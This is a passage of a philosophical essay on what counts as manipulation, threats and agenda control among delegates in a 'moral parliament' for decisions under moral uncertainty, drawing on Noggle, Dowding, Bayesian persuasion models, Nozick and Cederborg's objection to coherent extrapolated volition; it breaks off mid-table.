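Any account on which manipulators lead people away from their reasons has to say which reasons those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, and warns that these accounts are difficult to evaluate until they specify which kind they mean. In ordinary life people can often leave this vague. Othello's reasons don't support killing Desdemona on any moral view we take seriously, so we can say that Iago led him astray without settling which view is right. But delegates in a moral parliament disagree about which moral view is right.

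A neutral chair of Kira's parliament couldn't use this test to judge whether the slaughterhouse film was manipulative without deciding whether pigs' suffering matters, which is one of the questions that divide the delegates. If it does matter, the converts have begun to respond to a reason they had all along. If it doesn't, the film has led them away from their reasons by making them care about something irrelevant. If the chair already knew which theory was right, Kira wouldn't need the delegates to decide what to order.

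Kira's probabilities don't settle it either. The theories that count pigs' welfare have the same total probability as the theory that counts only humans, and the rule against pork may have nothing to do with suffering. Even if her probabilities favoured one side, using them here would count them twice, because they already determine how many seats each view gets. The chair would let views with many seats keep their converts because she thought those views were probably right, and would make views with few seats give theirs back.

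The chair could instead judge each delegate by the values it held before the debate. Gorin considers a similar standard, on which the function of reason is to help people achieve their own ends, given their beliefs and values. By that standard, a humans-only delegate that comes to care about pigs for their own sake has made a mistake, however good the argument was, because a policy that sometimes puts pigs first will serve the delegate's original aim less well. The standard therefore rules out all value shifts, even those the principal would have welcomed.

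This standard is also too lenient in other cases. Gorin imagines a man, Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find, and after reflection Jacques kills himself. Jacques reasoned well given what he valued, so by this standard James did not bypass or undermine his reason. Judging converts by the values they hold after the debate would be even worse, because every successful conversion would then be justified by the values it produced.

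Another approach is to judge speakers by their own standards, which Jongepier and Klenk note avoids having to identify objective ones. The chair would ask whether the delegate who showed the film thought that distress was an appropriate response to it, and could answer without deciding which moral theory is true. This is more neutral, but an honest fanatic would easily pass the test. The test could also count ordinary arguments as manipulative, because delegates share so few premises with their listeners that they often need to argue from ones they reject. A utilitarian who tells a no-pork delegate that its rule also covers gelatine may not think that the rule gives anyone a reason to act.

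The chair can still rule on some cases without taking sides. No theory in Kira's parliament implies that the moral status of pigs depends on who spoke first, or that mentioning one experiment three times makes it three experiments. Each delegate could object to such influences, and to false evidence about clams, from within its own theory. The chair can therefore use a reason-tracking test for factual corrections and for many arguments about what a theory implies. But when a delegate changes its ultimate aim without any such error, the chair can't apply the test until someone decides which aims are right.

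Disagreement about aims also makes false accusations of manipulation easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over a book in which two economists, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, called various sales practices manipulative. The critic Sarah Skwire accused them of inferring that customers had been manipulated because they had made choices the economists thought irrational. B's remaining advocates may reason the same way about the 20 delegates they lost, especially if they can't imagine an honest reason for leaving B.

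## Trickery, framing and selective evidence

A chair who can't say which aims are right can still ask what a speaker was trying to do to the listener. Many philosophers think manipulation is a kind of trickery. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and on this view a manipulator tries to give someone any faulty state of mind, such as an exaggerated fear or a fixation on something irrelevant.

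### Leading people astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* contains the best-known version of the trickery account. Noggle imagines that people have psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on their decision. Desires should match a person's own view of what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's levers away from these settings.

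A manipulator can trick someone without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. This is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. Jack hopes that anxiety will make Jill easier to bully. In another example, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul encourages Peter to be angry with her when mild regret would be appropriate.

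The same technique can be manipulative or innocent, depending on the speaker's aim. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail to get a listener to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", because the speaker is trying to move the levers towards their ideal settings. The delegate who showed the slaughterhouse film was doing the same if it thought the others gave too little weight to pigs. A delegate who did not care about pigs and only wanted to split the humans-only party would be manipulating its audience by showing the same film.

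Anne Barnhill's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that the faulty state of mind is typically against the target's self-interest, or probably is in the circumstances. Her definition would exclude many lies that people tell for the listener's own good.

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't require trickery. In his example, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, expecting that their anger will put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he hasn't given his opponents a faulty emotion, but he seems to have manipulated them. A delegate could use this tactic by insulting the all-animals party just before a vote. A defender of the trickery account might reply that the delegate is tricking the audience, which mistakes justified anger for fanaticism, but this reply works only if the audience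 makes that mistake.

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) replaces the levers with a simpler definition of manipulation, as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Including processes is useful for a parliament. If an advocate repeats one experiment until a delegate is nearly certain that clams suffer, the conclusion may be true, but the delegate made a mistake in reaching it. Noggle also tries to cover pressure by arguing that people who give in to it act against their own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument may not convince everyone.

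### Sincere advocates of false views

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle considers defining the ideal settings by objective standards, the target's opinion or the influencer's opinion, and chooses the influencer's. One reason is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong, but he isn't lying. The other reason is that a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who can't tell whether they are breaking it, and speakers at least know what they believe.

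The target's opinion is a poor standard for judging manipulation because the target may already be wrong. In *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that defends a version of the trickery account, Dunstan (2023) imagines a liar whose target already believes the lie. Hearing it takes her no further from what she considers ideal, so by her standards the liar has not acted manipulatively.

In Kira's parliament, who counts as a manipulator depends heavily on whether we use the speaker's standards or objective ones. Her four theories contradict each other, so at most one is right. The largest has 40 of the 100 delegates, so at least 60 are arguing for a false view. If manipulation means trying to give someone an objectively false belief, all of them are manipulators whenever they try to win a convert, however honest they are. Dunstan makes a similar objection about the scholars who taught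 that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids. They were wrong, but it would be strange to say they manipulated their students. By the speaker's standards, being wrong isn't enough to make a delegate a manipulator.

Jason Hanna prefers objective standards because of cases like that of a cult leader who recruits people with the usual cult methods and sincerely believes that these methods help them see the truth. The leader's sincerity doesn't seem to excuse him. Dunstan replies that the methods themselves are insincere. In "love bombing", for example, members show a recruit a great deal of affection that they don't feel. They know they are misleading the recruit about how much they care, even if they think the deception will lead the recruit to a more important truth. This seems right, and it lets the chair ask whether a delegate was honest about its evidence and feelings without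 asking whether its theory is true.

A person can also be sincere only because they haven't checked whether they are right. In one of Dunstan's examples, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing whether it is, and it contains butter. He wasn't trying to mislead her, but he made no effort to avoid it, and Dunstan widens the definition to include such recklessness. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that an account based on the influencer's opinion must consider whether that opinion is valid, and should require the influencer to identify with the other person. On that view, a conservationist's delegate that had never considered what the farm means to the farmer could hardly defend itself by saying it sincerely thought the farmer's delegate should care less about the farm.

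Judging manipulation by the speaker's own standards, as Noggle's account does, has an awkward result for delegates who serve a principal without sharing her values. Suppose the farmer's delegate has privately decided that the valley should be forest but goes on arguing for the farm, as a lawyer might for a guilty client. It is trying to convince others of something it thinks is false, so on Noggle's account it is manipulating them. It would not be manipulating them if it abandoned the farmer and argued for the forest. One solution is for everybody to understand that delegates speak on behalf of their principals. "The farmer's case is that this land has a value no forest could replace" is an honest statement even from a delegate who disagrees.

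A party's speech may also have many authors. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, asks whose opinion decides whether a campaign advertisement is manipulative if dozens of people worked on it and only some thought its reasons were bad. If 40 delegates draft a speech together and 15 think its main argument is worthless, the speaker's standards don't clearly determine whether the speech is manipulative.

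### Arguing from someone else's premises

The political theorist Keith Dowding asks instead what honest persuasion requires. According to Noggle's summary of his conditions, speakers must offer the reasons that actually convinced them. They must want to find the truth with the listener, or in some contexts to reach an agreement, and be willing to change their minds if the other side has the better argument. Any emotion they express must be genuine, and it must have the same cause in the listener as in the speaker. So a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party can't honestly frighten voters by talking about crime, even though his fear is real.

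These conditions seem to rule out a common form of moral argument, in which a speaker appeals to values that the listener holds but the speaker doesn't. For example, a utilitarian delegate wants to take the gelatine desserts off the menu because pig farming causes suffering. It could tell a no-pork delegate that the desserts are wrong because pigs aren't there for people to use, a claim the utilitarian delegate considers nonsense. If it pretends to believe the claim, it breaks Dowding's rule about reasons, as Gorin's sceptical candidate does by quoting Scripture.

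But the utilitarian could say openly that it rejects the rule against pork and point out that anyone who accepts the rule for that reason should refuse gelatine as well. This argument passes the test if it is meant to show only that the rule covers gelatine, because both delegates can accept that conclusion for the same reason. It fails if it is meant to show that the desserts should be removed, because the delegates' reasons for that differ.

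The stricter reading would forbid most argument between delegates with different moral theories, because they rarely support a motion for the same ultimate reason. The more lenient reading seems better. The no-pork delegate learns something about its own rule and knows that the speaker doesn't share that rule.

Delegates find it harder to meet the condition that speakers must be willing to change their minds. A delegate for a fixed theory can be open-minded about clams but not about the theory itself. When the debate turns to ultimate aims, a loyal delegate therefore can't join the shared search for truth that Dowding asks for, although it can still try to reach an agreement. If a designer required open-mindedness about everything, every honest speaker would have to be willing to give up the theory it represents.

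In *Power and persuasion* (2015), Dowding admits that the conditions are strict and that perhaps no actual deliberation fully meets them. He uses them to judge how manipulative a discussion is. His later paper with Alexandra Oprea, *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, reworks them as two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, and proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure the degree of manipulation. One natural way to apply such a test is to ask how much of the speaker's influence would survive if the speaker revealed everything about the attempt. The utilitarian who admits that it rejects the rule would keep its influence, because it has nothing left to reveal. The candidate who quotes Scripture would probably lose most of the votes he gained that way.

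### Ninety per cent survive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if she says that 10% die. Giving both figures doesn't solve the problem, because one of them has to come first.

If this is trickery, it must distort the patient's attention or emotions, since she has no false belief about the odds. By the speaker's standards, whether it is trickery depends on what the surgeon thinks of the patient's fear. A surgeon who believes that the word "die" frightens people more than a 10% risk justifies can talk about survival to correct for this. Another surgeon who thinks the patient is right to be afraid, but wants the operation to go ahead anyway, would be manipulating her with the same sentence.

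Gorin describes a less sympathetic doctor whose patient is ninety, has perhaps six months to live, and demands an expensive treatment for a condition that doesn't threaten her life. The doctor thinks that treating her would be futile and take scarce resources from somebody else. He doesn't intend to provide the treatment, but he doesn't want to tell her so. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, and she "refuses" it. She believes that nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile, so by her own values she should have kept insisting.

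The doctor breaks Dowding's rule about reasons by drawing his patient's attention to a risk that played no part in his own thinking, even if he could claim that he led her to the right decision. He would also do badly on a disclosure test, because if he explained himself, his patient would have every reason to renew her demand for the treatment. By contrast, a surgeon who says "I mentioned survival because people panic when I mention deaths" will probably keep most of her patients' consent.

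Perfectly rational delegates would treat the two percentages as the same fact, but moral descriptions are harder to translate into one another. Suppose a motion would end farming in the valley. The conservationist's delegate says it would let the forest return, and the farmer's delegate says it would drive a family off its land. A utilitarian can ignore the wording and count the consequences. But the difference between letting and driving may decide the vote of a delegate whose theory treats doing harm as worse than allowing it. The chair can't ask for a neutral description, because which differences between descriptions matter depends on the theory.

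### Steering a perfect reasoner

Even a delegate who is immune to framing depends on others for evidence. In Breakey's definition of rational manipulation, a speaker sincerely believes a claim and deliberately leaves out true evidence because it might mislead the listener into rejecting the claim. An advocate for the clams might know of an experiment in which injured clams didn't react, think it was badly designed, and not mention it because the other delegates would take it seriously. Breakey adds that the listener must have no compelling reason to expect the omission. In an openly adversarial parliament, everyone expects advocates to leave out unfavorable evidence, so this condition may not hold. If the other delegates know that an advocate is withholding a result, they can guess that it hurts the advocate's case.

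An advocate can steer a perfect reasoner without hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and correctly infers the chance of guilt from the result.

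If there is no investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three out of every seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
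| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A defendant with an incriminating result is guilty with probability 30 ÷ 60, or 50%, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

No honest investigation could produce more convictions. Suppose the judge convicts a share *c* of all defendants. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, since she requires a probability of at least 50%. But only 30% of all defendants are guilty, so

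0.5 × *c* ≤ 0.3, and therefore *c* ≤ 0.6

The judge's average estimate stays at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, just as Kira's average confidence in the rule against pork stayed at 20% across the study's possible findings. The prosecutor benefits because the verdict depends only on whether the estimate reaches 50%. She designs the investigation so that the judge's estimate just reaches 50% for each convicted defendant.

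The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everybody without one, she would be right about 70 defendants out of 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

A delegate could do the same with an experiment. Suppose the 30 delegates in Kira's parliament who count pigs but not clams would oppose the linguine if they thought clams were at least 50% likely to suffer, and they currently think the chance is 30%. An advocate for the clams who can choose the experiment has a 60% chance of winning all 30 votes, even if the advocate isn't eloquent and the delegates make no mistakes.

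### What rival persuaders can repair

Now suppose a defence lawyer can order tests too. She starts with the 60 defendants who have incriminating results, of whom 30 are guilty. If a test exposes one of the guilty, 59 uncertain cases remain, and 29 of those defendants are guilty. Their chance of guilt is now 49%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one innocent defendant. Half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. As long as any uncertainty remains, one side can gain from another test, so neither has a reason to stop until the judge knows the truth about everyone and convicts only the 30 who are guilty.

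Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove more generally that if each persuader can add any further information to what the others reveal, more competition can't reduce how much the listener learns and tends to increase it. This condition is demanding. A defence lawyer can't meet it if she has no money for tests or doesn't understand the prosecutor's tests. Competition also helps little if the persuaders all want the same verdict, since two prosecutors would have no reason to go beyond the original investigation. In a parliament, a party might face no opposition on a question because the people who would lose have no delegates.

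Opposing sides can also mislead each other by accident. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) models a group whose members all want the right answer to a factual question. Explaining evidence takes effort, so members speak only when they disagree with the current majority, and they reveal only evidence for their own side. When dissenters speak one at a time, the group reaches the same answer as if everyone had revealed everything. This holds if no two members have the same evidence, at least one member's private evidence is evenly balanced, and the public evidence is either balanced or disputed at the start. When all the dissenters speak at once, Ding and Pivato can guarantee the right answer only under much narrower conditions, including that no more than four members have evidence that leans one way.

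A small example in their model shows what can go wrong. Four delegates each know of one experiment suggesting that clams suffer, three each know of one suggesting that they don't, and an eighth knows of none. The experiments are all different and equally convincing, so the combined evidence favours suffering by four to three. The initial majority also believes that clams suffer, so the three dissenters present their experiments, all at once. Each of the other four now sees three experiments on one side and only its own on the other, and changes its mind. Everyone agrees that clams don't suffer, so nobody has a reason to mention the other four experiments. If the dissenters had taken turns, somebody would have answered each of them, and the group would have ended up on the right side. (Perfect reasoners might avoid this trap by remembering the first vote, which suggested that four delegates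 had evidence for suffering. In the model, delegates learn only from evidence that others reveal.)

Nobody in that group manipulated anyone, because all eight wanted the truth and told it. The prosecutor is harder to classify. She gives the judge no false beliefs, and a 50% estimate is exactly right for the defendants with incriminating results. The judge reasons correctly and knows how the investigation works, so it is hard to find trickery or a mistake. But the prosecutor isn't trying to find the truth together with the judge, which Dowding requires, and she deliberately chose an investigation that would make guilty and innocent defendants harder to tell apart.

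It seems better not to call this manipulation, because the judge's complaint is that the prosecutor alone decided what to investigate, not that he did anything to her mind. She could make that complaint even if he had chosen badly and won fewer convictions. If a parliament forbade manipulation but let one party design every experiment, that party could still win far more votes than it would have won on the facts.

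### Whether the imagined lottery tricks the delegates

Newberry and Ord's procedure depends on the delegates falsely believing that a lottery, rather than a vote count, will decide the outcome. This looks like simple trickery by the designer, and it is more harmful than it first appears.

Suppose a party with 51 delegates values its favourite option at 10 points, a compromise at 7 and its opponents' favourite at 0. If it believes the lottery is real, it expects 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 points from refusing the compromise, so it accepts. If it knew the truth, it would refuse and get all 10 points, so the false belief leaves it 3 points worse off. The other 49 delegates, if their scores mirror these, get 7 points instead of 0. By Barnhill's definition, the designer has probably manipulated the 51 but perhaps not the 49, although they all believe the same falsehood.

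The designer might say that a good belief for a delegate is one that leads to fair bargains, whether or not it is true. Dunstan considers a seducer who reasons similarly, thinking that the ideal belief is whatever his current partner finds attractive. Dunstan replies that the standards for belief are objective, and influencers can use their own opinions only to judge which beliefs meet them. The designer knows that there will be no lottery, so the belief fails the standard of truth even in the designer's own opinion. The deception also does as badly as possible on a disclosure test, because if the 51 found out, they would have no reason to make concessions.

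None of this matters if the delegates are imaginary. When Kira works out what deal they would reach if they believed in a lottery, she isn't deceiving anybody, because the decision is hers and she knows how it will really be made.

The objection is serious if the delegates are agents with beliefs of their own. Such delegates would also be hard to fool for long. In a real lottery, an option with 51% of the votes would win ten times in a row only about once in 840 tries, so perfect reasoners who saw this would start to suspect that the lottery was fake. The designer would have to hide the results or erase the delegates' memories, which would interfere with their minds even further. If the farmer asked why her delegate had given up half the valley when it had the votes to keep it all, the delegate would sincerely cite the fake lottery as its reason.

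Holding an actual lottery would remove the deception but bring back the risk of a widely unwanted result. The parties could also agree openly to bargain as if there were a lottery and to keep whatever deal resulted. They would need to agree before knowing how many seats each had, because a party that knew it had 51 would be giving up a certain win.

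## Pressure, threats and control of the agenda

Pressure can make a delegate vote against its own view. If a large party threatens to close the village school unless the farmer's delegate votes for the forest, the delegate may give in while still believing that the valley should stay farmland. Nobody has tricked it, and giving in may be the best it can do for the farmer.

### Pressure short of coercion

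Some philosophers count pressure as manipulation if it is too weak to be coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because he or she feels intimidated and wants to get on better with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Joel Feinberg likewise placed manipulation on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion, through coercion, to simple requests. Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so trickery can count as manipulation too.

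The amount of pressure in a parliament is a poor guide to whether delegates are being manipulated, because bargaining consists largely of pressure. A party with 40 seats may put a party with 10 in a very difficult position by refusing to trade, but the larger party has every right to refuse.

Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the person applying it targets a weakness that they think will leave the other person unable to resist. His account fits people better than delegates. Kira's no-pork delegates would give up almost anything else on the menu to keep pork off it, so other parties can demand large concessions from them. If an absolute rule is a weakness, most hard bargaining with these delegates is manipulation. If it isn't, then under Rudinow's account the other parties can propose a pork dish that none of them wants and demand concessions for withdrawing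 it, without manipulating anyone. That tactic seems wrong because nobody would have proposed the dish except to gain those concessions.

### Offers, warnings, threats and blackmail

An offer proposes to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat proposes to make them worse off if they don't. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that both definitions need a baseline, a situation to compare the proposal with. Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines in 1969: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. A proposal usually counts as the same thing, a threat or an offer, on both. People don't normally shoot strangers who refuse to hand over their money, and they ought not to, so a robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat on either baseline.

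In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes not to beat him tomorrow if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick thought we should use whichever course of events the recipient prefers, so he concluded that the owner is threatening the slave.

Suppose the conservationist's delegate wants the farmer's delegate to vote for the forest. It makes an offer if it promises to support new flood defences in return, when it would otherwise abstain. It gives a warning if it points out that ploughing up the hedges will lose the farmer the votes of the all-animals party, which the conservationist's delegate doesn't control. A warning describes what will happen anyway, so the listener is better off for hearing it. The conservationist's delegate makes a threat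 if it says it will vote to close the village school unless it gets its way, even though it has no objection to the school.

Blackmail is harder to classify because the blackmailer may threaten to do something legitimate. Suppose the farmer's delegate has privately come to prefer the forest, and the conservationist's delegate threatens to tell the farmer unless the farmer's delegate votes its way on another motion. The farmer may well be entitled to know. Kiener reports that some philosophers still count such a proposal as coercive, because it unduly ties a legitimate act to a demand. This threat works only if the farmer's delegate has something of its own to lose, such as its seat. A delegate that cared only about the farmer's interests would vote on the other motion as she would want and let the conservationist's delegate tell her.

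Ordinary bargaining can also look like a threat if the baseline is what happened last time. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. A delegate must also be free to ask more for its vote today than it did yesterday. The philosopher Michael Gorr takes a much stricter view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee, Gorr counts the offer as coercion. By that standard, a humans-only delegate who asks for something in return for giving up the pork pie is coercing the no-pork party, and most vote trading would be illegitimate.

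A more workable rule would let delegates demand concessions for giving up votes they would have cast anyway, but forbid them from taking up positions only to win concessions for dropping them. The chair would ask how a delegate would have voted if no deals were possible. Nobody has written such a rule into the design. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces a comment in which Bostrom stipulated that the imaginary parliamentarians should not engage in "blackmail etc." but said that he and Ord did not have a full specification of this.

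### Moving the disagreement point

In bargaining theory, the baseline is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a bargaining formula that picks the option with the largest weighted product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. They add that a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position.

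Suppose the farmer and the conservationist have equal weight and are dividing a 100-hectare valley. Each cares only about how much land their side gets. If the talks fail, the farmer keeps 40 hectares, 20 go back to forest, and a legal dispute makes the other 40 useless to both. An agreement would free those 40 hectares. The product of the two gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets 20 more than its fallback. The farmer ends up with 60 hectares and the forest with 40.

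Now the conservationist's delegates announce that they will flood most of the valley if the talks fail, which would leave each side with only ten hectares. This makes an agreement worth 80 hectares more than no agreement. The sides share that gain equally, so each gets 40 hectares on top of its fallback of ten, and they split the valley 50–50. The threat gains the forest ten hectares without being carried out and without changing anyone's values, even though a flood would reduce the forest's own fallback by ten hectares.

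In real negotiations, the farmer's delegate could ask whether the other side would really carry out its threat. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The designer therefore has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. It could be the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's favourite option wins with that theory's probability, or something external such as doing nothing. If the designer fixes it in advance, a delegate gains nothing by threatening a flood. But the designer's choice can itself give some delegates the leverage a threat would have given them.

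### Delegates who sincerely want harm

If the delegates in a moral parliament can't reach a deal, the fallback is a "random dictator" chosen by an imagined lottery, so each party has some chance of getting exactly what it wants. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg objects to the leverage this creates. He imagines a parliament that votes once, on what kind of AI should replace the present one. A tiny number of fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. They value this punishment, so their threat to impose it isn't a bluff.

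Both the fanatics' and the heretics' delegates believe that a lottery decides the outcome. The fanatics' delegates would vote for the maximum punishment, which they believe has a small chance of winning, but they would prefer to be nearly certain of a lesser one. Most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser punishment rather than risk the maximum, and it wins the actual count. The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a vast number of minds that each heretic cares about intensely and torments them for longer than the universe has existed.

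A note signed with Yudkowsky's initials on Arbital's page about coherent extrapolated volition accepts the objection and gives a simpler example. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If we score heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100, the other 99% expect the lottery to give them

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore settle for a future where they get nothing, and the 1% could take everything. If hell scored −10,000, their expected score would be −99.01, so they would accept something almost as bad as the first hell. The note concludes that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. It adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including Yudkowsky, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

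Banning blackmail would not solve this, because the fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if no deals were possible. Like Nozick's slave owner, they propose to do less harm than they otherwise would. A rule that lets delegates ask for something in return for giving up sincere votes would protect the fanatics. The chair could call their proposal a threat only by using the moral baseline and deciding that heretics don't deserve punishment, which the fanatics dispute.

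Without the imagined lottery, the thought experiment fails, but Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Plant starts instead by giving each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability. That doesn't help if causing harm takes few resources, because the 1% could use their share to make others suffer and the sum would still come to −0.01. Using "doing nothing" as the fallback would work better, because the 99% would then get 0 without a deal and could refuse anything worse. However, it would favour whoever is happy with things as they are. If the whole valley is already farmland, the farmer loses nothing when the talks fail, and the conservationist has to give something up for every hectare.

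Cederborg's own solution is to restrict which preferences count. He thinks the root of the problem is that an individual, whom he calls Steve, has no meaningful influence over which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. He sees the same fault in any AI that does what a group wants. Under his modified rule, the AI ignores a preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish Steve, and nobody would have to offer them concessions to give it up.

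Cederborg presents this as a large family of possible designs, and thinks that almost any common-sense reading of the rule would deal with his example. Other cases are less clear. Fanatics who believed that pain saves souls could describe their wish as concern for Steve's well-being. A conservationist's wish for more forest isn't about the farmer, so the rule might not protect the farmer even if she would lose her farm to the forest. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to Kira's parliament, because a moral theory has no well-being and can't approve of anything.

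### Choosing the options and their order

A party can also win by controlling what the others vote on. The political scientist William Riker called this "heresthetics", a word he coined in 1984 for the strategic manipulation of the setting in which people reach a decision. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle explain in *William Harrison Riker* that he contrasted it with rhetoric, which involves persuasion.

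Noggle illustrates the difference with a case of Rudinow's. A psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, take him to the clinic and suggest that it keep him overnight. Smith has deceived the police, but he gets admitted by leaving the admitting officer no workable alternative. Noggle thinks a wrecking amendment works on legislators in a similar way. Suppose the conservationists and the all-animals party have enough votes to turn the valley into forest. The farmer's delegate, who has no interest in hunting, proposes an amendment to allow hunting there, and it passes with the hunters' support. The all-animals delegates then vote against the forest, and the farm survives.

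The order of votes can be just as powerful. Newberry and Ord describe a pattern of preferences that makes a parliament's choices inconsistent. Applied to the valley, with three parties of equal size, it looks like this:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Farm | Forest | Lake |
| Foresters | Forest | Lake | Farm |
| Anglers | Lake | Farm | Forest |

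Two of the three parties prefer the farm to the forest, two prefer the forest to the lake, and two prefer the lake to the farm. If the delegates vote sincerely on two options at a time, a chair who wants the farm can hold the vote between the forest and the lake first. The forest wins that vote, then loses to the farm. By starting with a different pair, the chair could get the forest or the lake instead.

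Delegates who saw this coming might vote differently in the first round, but foresight may not save them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and three voters who anticipate every later move. The agenda setter likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. The voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
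|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The current policy is *z*, which all three voters prefer to *w*. In each of three rounds, the setter proposes a replacement for the current policy, and the majority decides. She proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and wins every vote.

The explanation works backward from the last round. With one round left, she could replace *z* with *y*, because voters 2 and 3 prefer *y*. With two rounds left, she could replace *z* with *x*, because voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to the *y* they would otherwise end up with. In the first round, the voters therefore know that rejecting *y* will lead to *x* and accepting it will lead to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so both vote for *y*, even though voter 1 likes *y* least of all the policies. Voters 1 and 3 would both do better with a binding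 agreement to keep *z*, but the model doesn't allow such agreements.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds for many problems of dividing a budget, and almost always when policies differ along three or more dimensions. Her power depends on being able to choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. If she had to fix the whole agenda in advance, the best she could get in this example would be *x*. Other models suggest that she also loses much of her power if the voting has no deadline.

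It is less clear how often politicians have won this way. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes many of Riker's historical cases, including a wrecking amendment to a school funding bill (in the chapter *Assuming irrational actors*). But the models show that a chair could win this way even against delegates whose values and reasoning were faultless.

Newberry and Ord recommend setting motions by common sense. A single vote on everything would remove the problem of order, but they think it would be too complicated to be of much practical use. Someone would still have to choose the options. In the earlier example, A has 30 delegates, B has 45 and C has 25. Suppose A's advocates add a near-copy of B's favourite option. B's delegates like the two versions about equally and believe that a lottery will decide, so they see no harm in splitting their votes 23 to 22, which in a real lottery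 would still give them a 45% chance of getting one version or the other. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so A wins with 30.

Replacing the vote with the bargaining formula doesn't remove the advantage of adding options. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a donor divides his confidence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans. He can fund cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets about veganism or the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with random chemicals to study migraine. Suppose the theories have equal weight, and each theory's fallback is its score for the worst project on the list. The formula then picks the project with the largest product of gains:

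| Project | All-species score | Humans-only score | Product without the rat project | Product with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
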